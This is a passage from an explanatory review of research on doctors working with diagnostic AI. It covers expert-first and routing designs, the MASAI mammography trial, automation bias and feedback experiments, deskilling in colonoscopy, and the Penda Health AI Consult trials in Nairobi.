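Expert-first designs are meant mainly to protect patients when the advice is wrong, not to raise average accuracy when it is good. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they provide that protection. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half the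 participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the sound. The other half recorded an answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

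Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's advice did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the expert-first group was right 52% of the time and the AI-first group 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The expert-first group's unaided judgments of the sounds did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, but participants then changed right answers to wrong ones because the AI disagreed.

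Few participants noticed the decline. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned it when asked about the experiment, and only 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed. Their average trust in the AI had fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale by the time it was wrong about everything. Those who judged first lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although their answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

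This seems to be the opposite of what happened in the ECG study, where readers who judged first stuck with their own answers. How the experts compared themselves with the software may explain the difference. The heart-sound participants rated their listening skills as average and believed the AI was nearly perfect. Committing to an answer first may make confident experts more attached to it but have little effect on less confident ones. No study has tested this directly, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

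The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue may have affected the results, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. The software also failed more suddenly than a hospital is likely to experience, since software rarely goes from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. But a slower decline would be even harder for a busy doctor to notice. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers can monitor results over many patients, so they are better able to detect a malfunction than any one physician.

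These experiments therefore don't support Brode's advice as a way to make doctors more accurate. When the AI's advice was reasonably good, doctors did significantly better seeing it first in two of three tasks, and the third showed no clear difference. The test with failing advice showed no overall benefit from judging first. The better arguments for Brode's advice concern effects over years, which hour-long experiments can't test. A doctor who always sees the AI's answer first may lose the ability to work without it, and Schlicker and colleagues note that independent assessments may help preserve diagnostic skill.

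When experts judge first, they also provide the unaided answers needed to count reliance patterns. For this reason, Cabitza and colleagues recommend expert-first designs when a hospital introduces software and at regular intervals afterward, even though they found AI-first more accurate. A hospital that prefers AI-first for routine work could require experts to judge a random sample of cases before seeing the advice. This would take little time and show whether the experts still have something to add.

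### Advice only on disagreement or suspected error

Most advice confirms what the expert already thinks. The expert-first ECG readers and their advice were both right or both wrong on 584 of 840 decisions. On those decisions, seeing the advice corrected one wrong answer and never made a right answer wrong. If the software had shown its advice only when it disagreed with the reader, the readers would have lost almost nothing. They would have had 256 pieces of advice to consider, plus any cases in which the two were wrong in different ways.

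In the invented example, the radiologist would read all 100 X-rays alone and take a second look at 18. The software is right about 12 of those, so an alert is worth her attention. Sending alerts only when the software rates an error as fairly likely would further reduce the number of second looks, but she would miss some corrections. An alert system in Kenyan clinics works similarly.

The absence of an alert is also advice, because the radiologist can infer from it that the software agrees with her. In the example, she would be right on 78 of those 82 X-rays, or 95%. This is useful to know, but it could tempt her to read faster, expecting the software to catch what she misses, and it would not catch the 4 X-rays that both get wrong. The FDA worries about this error of omission, and a hospital would miss it if it tested only how doctors responded to alerts.

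Breast screening offers a way around this because the radiologists don't need to see the software's output. In many European programs, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a conference discusses the doubtful ones. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which software acted as a third reader. The radiologists read without seeing its results, and any examination it scored above a set risk level went to the conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readers did better than the usual two, and the only extra time went into discussing the flagged examinations.

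An AI third reader is useful if it misses different cancers from the other two readers, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, at least one human first reader missed 15 of 95 cancers and the AI missed 8. Six of the 15 were lobular cancers, which often grow without forming a distinct lump, and four appeared only as an asymmetry between the breasts. The AI missed none of the cancers that appeared as asymmetries. Seven of its eight misses were masses, and they tended to be smaller. These numbers are too small to support firmer conclusions.

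How a clinic settles disagreements can matter as much as the software. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, examined set-ups in which AI replaced or joined the human readers as an independent reader. Depending on the set-up, the change in the number of women called back for more tests ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise. Calling back everyone flagged by either reader will catch more cancers but also alarm more healthy women. Sending disagreements to a conference avoids some of those false alarms, but it takes up radiologists' time and brings back the problem of asking experts to weigh the software's opinion.

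### Routing each case to one party

*Routing* avoids that problem. A rule sends each case to either the software or the expert, whichever is likely to be more reliable, and only that one decides. Agarwal and colleagues preferred this division of labor to showing radiologists the AI's predictions.

CoDoC, a system that Google researchers and their collaborators published in 2023, is a well-known example. It learns from past cases for which it has the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. From these it works out the range of scores in which clinicians have been more reliable than the software. For a new case with score *s*, the rule is to let the software decide if

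Pr(software right | score s) > Pr(expert right | score s),

and otherwise to send the case to the expert.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past X-rays, on which the software was right 900 times and its radiologists 840 times. It divides them by the software's cancer score:

| Cancer score | X-rays | Software right | Radiologist right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 582 | 528 | software |
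| Middle | 250 | 180 | 200 | radiologist |
| High | 150 | 138 | 112 | software |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **900** | **840** | |

Routing gets 582 + 200 + 138 = 920 X-rays right. This is complementarity, two points above the software alone, and the radiologists read only a quarter of the X-rays. They see no advice, so they can't rely on it too much or too little.

Routing still does worse than a perfect chooser because it picks the better party for a whole group of X-rays, not for each one. In the middle group, the software was right on some X-rays that the radiologist got wrong, and routing misses those corrections.

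The software's 30 errors on X-rays with low or high scores are more worrying, because no radiologist will read those X-rays. These errors include the broken-leg cases. For example, the software may give an old scar a very high cancer score because it never received the X-ray from six years ago, and the score doesn't show that anything is missing. A routing rule could also use information about the patient, such as whether earlier X-rays exist, but somebody would have to think of that in advance.

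Once routing stops radiologists from reading the low-score X-rays, the hospital also no longer learns how they would have done on them, so the table above slowly goes out of date. To keep it current, the hospital would have to keep sending a random sample of X-rays to both the radiologists and the software. The radiologists would also spend their days on the hardest cases, with fewer ordinary X-rays to keep them in practice. With software that abstains, as discussed above, the expert also gets some cases without advice, but still makes every decision.

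### The MASAI trial

The largest test of anything like routing is MASAI, a randomized trial in the Swedish breast screening program, though it never left a mammogram to the software alone. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

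*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January. Researchers randomized 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, then waited two years to count *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round. The detection rates below are from an earlier analysis of the trial, as reported in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

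| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, with no increase in missed cancers. This is impressive because the trial measured what happened to actual patients.

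Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 compared with 93, but does not quite show that the AI prevented interval cancers. The trial set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. It met that goal with a ratio of 0.88, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, is still compatible with a small increase. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, but the researchers did not test those differences statistically.

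The rise in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031), but sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it goes up whenever screening finds more, even if just as many appear later. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 came to light in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after those two years, or never. Finding the ones that would have surfaced later could save lives, but finding the others means treating women for a disease that would not have harmed them. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, which can spread, but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, so overdiagnosis is somewhat less of a concern.

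MASAI also can't show how much of these results came from routing. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so they were still weighing its advice. The marks may have helped them find more cancers while the routing saved them time. Separating the two effects would take a trial in which the software's scores routed the work but some radiologists saw no marks.

Other studies suggest that routing alone mostly saves work. In the meta-analysis, routing set-ups cut radiologists' initial reads by 44% to 70% and callbacks by an average of 11%. Most found about as many cancers as conventional reading, though MASAI was a clear exception, with a higher detection rate. Unlike MASAI, some of these set-ups let the software clear low-risk mammograms without any human reading. There is some evidence from ScreenTrustCAD that this could be safe, since the AI alone found 98% as many cancers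 as two radiologists (95% CI 93% to 104%).

A routing rule's effect also depends on the software version. The comparison of software versions found that version 2.1 gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7, which MASAI used. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would therefore have read more of these cancers. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, the ones screening had missed, so more than half of them would still have gone to a single radiologist, with a score suggesting lower risk. A hospital has to recheck the cutoffs with every update, because the same score may no longer mean the same risk.

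## Training experts and giving them feedback

An explanation is most useful to someone who has already learned which of the software's explanations tend to come with correct advice. Suppose the software names a feature as the reason for each cancer warning. Its warnings are usually right when it names a ragged border, but usually wrong when it names a dense patch near the collarbone, where bones overlap. Both reasons sound plausible. A radiologist can tell which to trust only if she has seen many explanations and then found out what the patients had.

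Beginners may know too little to judge an AI's explanation. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation.

Experts can learn from outcome feedback, which means finding out the right answer after each decision, but this can take many cases. In the earlier example, the radiologist did better once somebody told her that the software was weak on images taken at the bedside. To discover this herself, she would have to notice that she is right in about five of every seven disagreements with the software on bedside images. Only seven such disagreements come up per 100 X-rays, so collecting 20 would take nearly 300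 X-rays, and she would need a confirmed diagnosis for every disagreement.

### Why the right answer often never arrives

Doctors rarely get such good feedback. It can come late, as in the MASAI trial, where researchers waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. It can also be noisy, because patients sometimes recover after the wrong treatment or die after the right one. Often doctors get no feedback at all, and whether they get any can depend on what they decided.

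Suppose the software warns of cancer on 40 X-rays that the radiologist would have called harmless. On 20 of them the explanation convinces her, so she orders a CT scan, and 8 of these patients turn out to have cancer. On the other 20 the explanation looks odd and she dismisses the warning. Five of these patients also have cancer, but without a scan it is found only a year or more later, perhaps at another hospital. She can learn from the scans that warnings with convincing explanations are right 40% of the time, but as long as she dismisses the others, she won't learn that they are right 25% of the time. That rate is high enough to justify a scan if missing a cancer is five times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan.

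### What the re-analysis found

Berger and colleagues suspected that the disappointing average in the meta-analysis of 106 experiments arose partly because participants had no chance to learn. In the August 27, 2026 version of their re-analysis, they found that only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions that provided outcome feedback. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. In a session that short, the radiologist would see about two disagreements on bedside images.

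They then compared the results with and without feedback. A positive g means that people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. Each credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to the statistical model.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | g against the better party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
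| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss. When people also got feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval includes zero, so this is not yet evidence that explanations and feedback together produce complementarity. The two estimates differed by 0.60 (95% interval 0 to 0.94). Feedback seemed to make no difference when people saw no explanations. This fits Berger and colleagues' view that people use feedback to learn which explanations to trust. If feedback mainly taught them how accurate the AI was overall, it should have helped without explanations too.

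The main weakness of these comparisons is that they are between different studies. None of the 74 randomly assigned people to get feedback or go without, so the studies that gave feedback may have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding each characteristic from the original meta-analysis to the model in turn, and the direction of the results held in all 12 versions. But they couldn't adjust for unrecorded characteristics, and only 24 effect sizes combined feedback and explanations, so a few unusual experiments could have a large influence.

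The law-school experiment by Bansal and colleagues, one of the ten feedback studies, also gives a reason for doubt. Participants received feedback but did no better with explanations than without them. Both conditions were part of the same study, so differences between studies can't explain the result.

The benefit of feedback could also be larger than the re-analysis suggests. Most of the studies reported only average accuracy over the whole session, which mixes people's first attempts with their later, practiced ones. Berger and colleagues found three datasets with results for each decision. In these, participants gradually learned to side with the more accurate AI, but only if they had informative signals.

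It's harder to say what these findings mean for hospitals. In the feedback studies, people predicted reoffending or basketball results, screened baggage, or sorted recycling, and the task closest to medicine was classifying images of livers. Nearly all the studies told participants the right answer after every decision, feedback that radiologists almost never get.

### When the advice shapes the evidence

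Physicians can also see many patient outcomes and learn little from them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments in which a total of 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with the fictitious "Lyndsay syndrome." An AI had labeled 30 of each physician's 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

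In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterward, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled less sensitive | Correct |
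|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: drug works** | | | |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2: drug is useless** | | | |
| Patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

This happened partly because the physicians' own prescriptions made the labels look right. In the first experiment, they treated on average about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the other 30. At the programmed rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients correctly. To find the error, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients. The comparison of untreated patients was nearly impossible because the "highly sensitive" group had only about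 three.

But the physicians also neglected good evidence. In the second experiment, they treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. Treated and untreated patients recovered at about the same rate, yet the physicians rated the drug at 47 out of 100 for this group. Physicians who treated more of these patients tended to rate it higher, perhaps because they had seen more people take the drug and then get better.

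The labels caused the difference in ratings between the two groups, because the groups differed in no other way. But no group worked without labels, so the physicians might have overrated a useless drug even without them. The problem may not be specific to AI, because the same researchers got similar results in an earlier experiment with members of the public, where they did not present the labels as coming from an AI.

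It was also fairly reasonable for the physicians to trust the labels at first. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Doctors usually follow established classifications, with good reason. Vinas and colleagues accept this as a possible defense of the treatment decisions, but argue that the effectiveness ratings should still have reflected the recoveries the physicians saw.

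These experiments don't contradict the re-analysis, because the physicians received a different kind of feedback. They learned whether each patient had recovered, but never whether the label was correct. Someone answering a law-school question learns the correct answer whatever they or the AI chose, and that feedback can correct how much they rely on advice. When advice influences who gets a drug or a scan, it also influences which outcomes the expert sees, so experience can strengthen a mistaken belief.

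A hospital can get around this by using past X-rades for which it knows the diagnosis, including those of patients whose original radiologist saw no reason for a scan. The radiologist would judge each image, see the software's advice and explanation, make a final decision, and then immediately learn the diagnosis. The set should include many cases where she and the software disagree, since she learns little about when to trust it from cases where both are right. It should also include enough ordinary cases that she doesn't overestimate how often the software is wrong. The studies that Berger and colleagues re-analyzed all took place in a laboratory or online, so none tested this kind of training in routine care.

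### A 20-hour course and planted errors

Hospitals more often train staff with a general course about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), a randomized trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, shows that physicians who have taken such a course can still be vulnerable to wrong advice. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional references.

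Half the physicians had access to the model's recommendations as written. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. In one of these three, which Bihorac describes, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that affects the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electrical test of the muscles that did not appear in the case.

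| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors planted in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three and the altered cases were about as hard as the rest, the physicians given flawed advice got the top diagnosis right on about 62% of the altered cases. They therefore resisted most of the errors but still did much worse than colleagues with sound advice.

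The trial does not measure the effect of the course, because all the physicians took it. Without the training, physicians given the flawed advice might also have scored 73%, or they might have scored 60%. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups a mixture of sound and flawed advice. A useful course would help physicians reject more errors without making them reject more good advice. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

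Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a warning signal that combined an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light based on the average of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

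This result is promising for warning signals, but it may overstate how well they work. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistakes, models trained on similar data may repeat them, and the light could stay green. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

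### Do experts lose skill?

Training may also have to preserve the skills experts had before the software arrived. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

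Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centers who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers introduced AI software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, excluding the first 100 at each center while staff got used to it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5).

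A drop that large could matter to patients, but the endoscopists' working conditions had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Endoscopists may have had less time for each one, and the researchers had no data on inspection time. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

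*Regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could also explain some of the drop. The center with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, saw it fall by 12 points. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men also ended at 22.4%, but they had started at 25.2%, and their drop could easily be due to chance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, which is somewhat reassuring because these are the more dangerous ones.

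Later evidence is less worrying. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

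| Endoscopists | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced group while it was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting gain for that group and no significant loss for either group. A moderate loss is still possible, since the confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced endoscopists gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

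A three-year, single-center study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in endoscopists' performance when they worked without AI. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved, while those with low rates did not change. The study team included developers of the software, and over three years the endoscopists could have improved for reasons other than using AI.

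The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. It could be a loss of attention more than ability, since an earlier experiment found that endoscopists moved their eyes less over the screen when the software was marking polyps. Endoscopists who are used to the marks may search less thoroughly on days without them.

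Even a temporary effect would make augmentation harder to measure. In the Polish centers, the detection rate after the introduction of AI was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, a difference of almost three points. Before anyone used the software, the rate was 28.4%. If regular use of AI lowers experts' unaided performance, a trial that alternates days with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit. A hospital should therefore measure its experts' unaided accuracy before it installs the software.

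In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice is acceptable if doctors use the attention AI frees for other parts of the job, such as inspecting more of the bowel wall. They recommend practising regularly with the AI off, and monitoring performance separately with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers say their study generated a hypothesis, and call for rigorous trials to test it.

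### Students whom an AI questions

Students who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that experts risk losing. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Ong, Sui and colleagues warn that fluent, ready-made answers may leave learners with shallower knowledge. In a 2026 preprint described by Bihorac, Fan and colleagues tested an alternative on fourth-year medical students in China. Some students could ask an AI for the answer, while others had one that only prompted them to explain their own thinking. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case.

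| How students started | Right diagnosis a week later |
|---|---|
| AI asked questions and gave no answers | 24.6% |
| AI gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

The students seem to have learned more from questions than from answers. Those who worked alone did worst, so struggling with a hard case without help was apparently not good training. This is a reason to be careful with practice sessions that switch the AI off and offer no other help, at least for beginners, who may need a teacher or a program to point out what they have overlooked.

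The result should be replicated before a medical school relies on it. The researchers randomized 496 students but analyzed only 389, and if weaker students were more likely to drop out of one group than another, the comparison would be misleading. The test also used a single case, and one group may happen to have practiced something closer to it. The students diagnosed without AI, so the trial measured how well they learned to reason by themselves, which is a different skill from recognizing when an AI's advice is wrong.

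## What happened when the tools reached patients

Hospitals have adopted diagnostic software before without good evidence that it helped patients. In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms, which marked suspicious areas for the radiologist to check. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for its use in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used such software on about three quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms. Large studies of everyday practice came later and found little benefit. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared 43 American facilities and found that at the seven that had started using the software, biopsies rose by about 20% while the number of cancers found barely changed. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues examined more than 600,000 digital mammograms and found that radiologists caught 85% of cancers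 with the software and 87% without it. Neither study randomized patients, but a large benefit would have been hard to miss in so many mammograms.

### A safety net for clinics in Nairobi

Few teams since MASAI have followed real patients after randomization. One of the first such trials of a language model took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often have no specialist to consult.

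Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's work during the visit. Each time the officer finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reads the record so far and returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow displays a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged. This expert-first design gives advice only when the software detects a possible error.

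NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's introduction at 15 clinics. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The first two columns of the table are approximate rates calculated from the published reductions.

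| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% CI) | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 6% (not significant) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) | 4% (not significant) |

The improvement in diagnosis and treatment became clear only after the first month, when Penda began to push officers to use the alerts. Until then, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, a similar rate to officers without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches, sped up the software and told each officer how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool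 and stayed at 40% among the rest. Because Penda made these changes together, the study can't show which mattered most.

Officers also began making fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. With the tool, the share of visits in which the software's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%. It didn't fall without the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, the opposite of the skill loss that worried researchers in Poland. Officers may have learned better medicine, or they may only have learned to write notes that GPT-4o doesn't flag.

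The same doubt applies to the error rates, because the reviewers judged written records and the tool encouraged officers to write more. By the end, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. A reviewer may rate a fuller note higher even if the patient received the same care. The reviewers also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors, with agreement scores of 0.22 to 0.29 out of 1. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

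The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and more than 60% of patients did not respond.

### A trial that followed the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a larger test of patient outcomes at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers called patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and harm such as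 a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the patients' groups, decided which events counted.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% CI 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). A ratio below 1 means that failure was less likely with the tool, but the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The unadjusted odds ratio, calculated from the table, is 1.08.

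The paper does not discuss this reversal, but an uneven mix of clinics is a likely reason. The trial randomized officers, so each group's patients came from the clinics where its officers worked. The Kawangware clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will have a higher raw failure rate.

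An invented example with two clinics shows how this can hide a benefit:

| | With the tool | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 failures in 2,000 patients (0.8%) | 35 in 3,500 (1.0%) |
| Clinic B | 96 in 3,000 (3.2%) | 60 in 1,500 (4.0%) |
| **Total** | **112 in 5,000 (2.2%)** | **95 in 5,000 (1.9%)** |

The tool prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic but looks harmful when the clinics are combined, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. The trial's statistical model avoids this error by accounting for the clinic. It also accounts for the officer, so that many failures under one busy officer don't count as independent evidence. In a related analysis, the estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates for individual clinics were very uncertain and the method pulls them toward the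 overall average.

The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide to the tool's effect, but its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so it remains uncertain whether the tool reduced failures. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. NPR reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily take that to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had failures, when slightly more did.

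The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. That was a lot to expect from a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13% in the earlier study.

### A thousand red alerts

The trial's physician panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how the officers responded to them.

| | Share of the 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| **The advice was** | |
| definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
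| mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| neutral | 4.0% |
| somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| **The officer followed it** | |
| fully | 19.5% |
| partly | 57.3% |
| not at all | 23.2% |
| **The officer's response was** | |
| justified | 28.4% |
| not justified | 71.6% |

The panel therefore approved about 92% of the advice but only 28% of the responses. The advice was rated neutral or worse in 82 alerts, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice the panel considered safe and appropriate. The officers' main problem seems to have been under-reliance, as it was for the ECG readers in Siena who judged first. The officers were still far more responsive than the physicians in the review mentioned earlier, who overrode more than 90% of automated alerts.

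Some officers may have had better reasons than the panel could see, because the panel judged from records, while the officers had the patient in the room and knew which drugs were in stock. One officer in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Advice can also be safe and appropriate but not worth a busy officer's time. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong.

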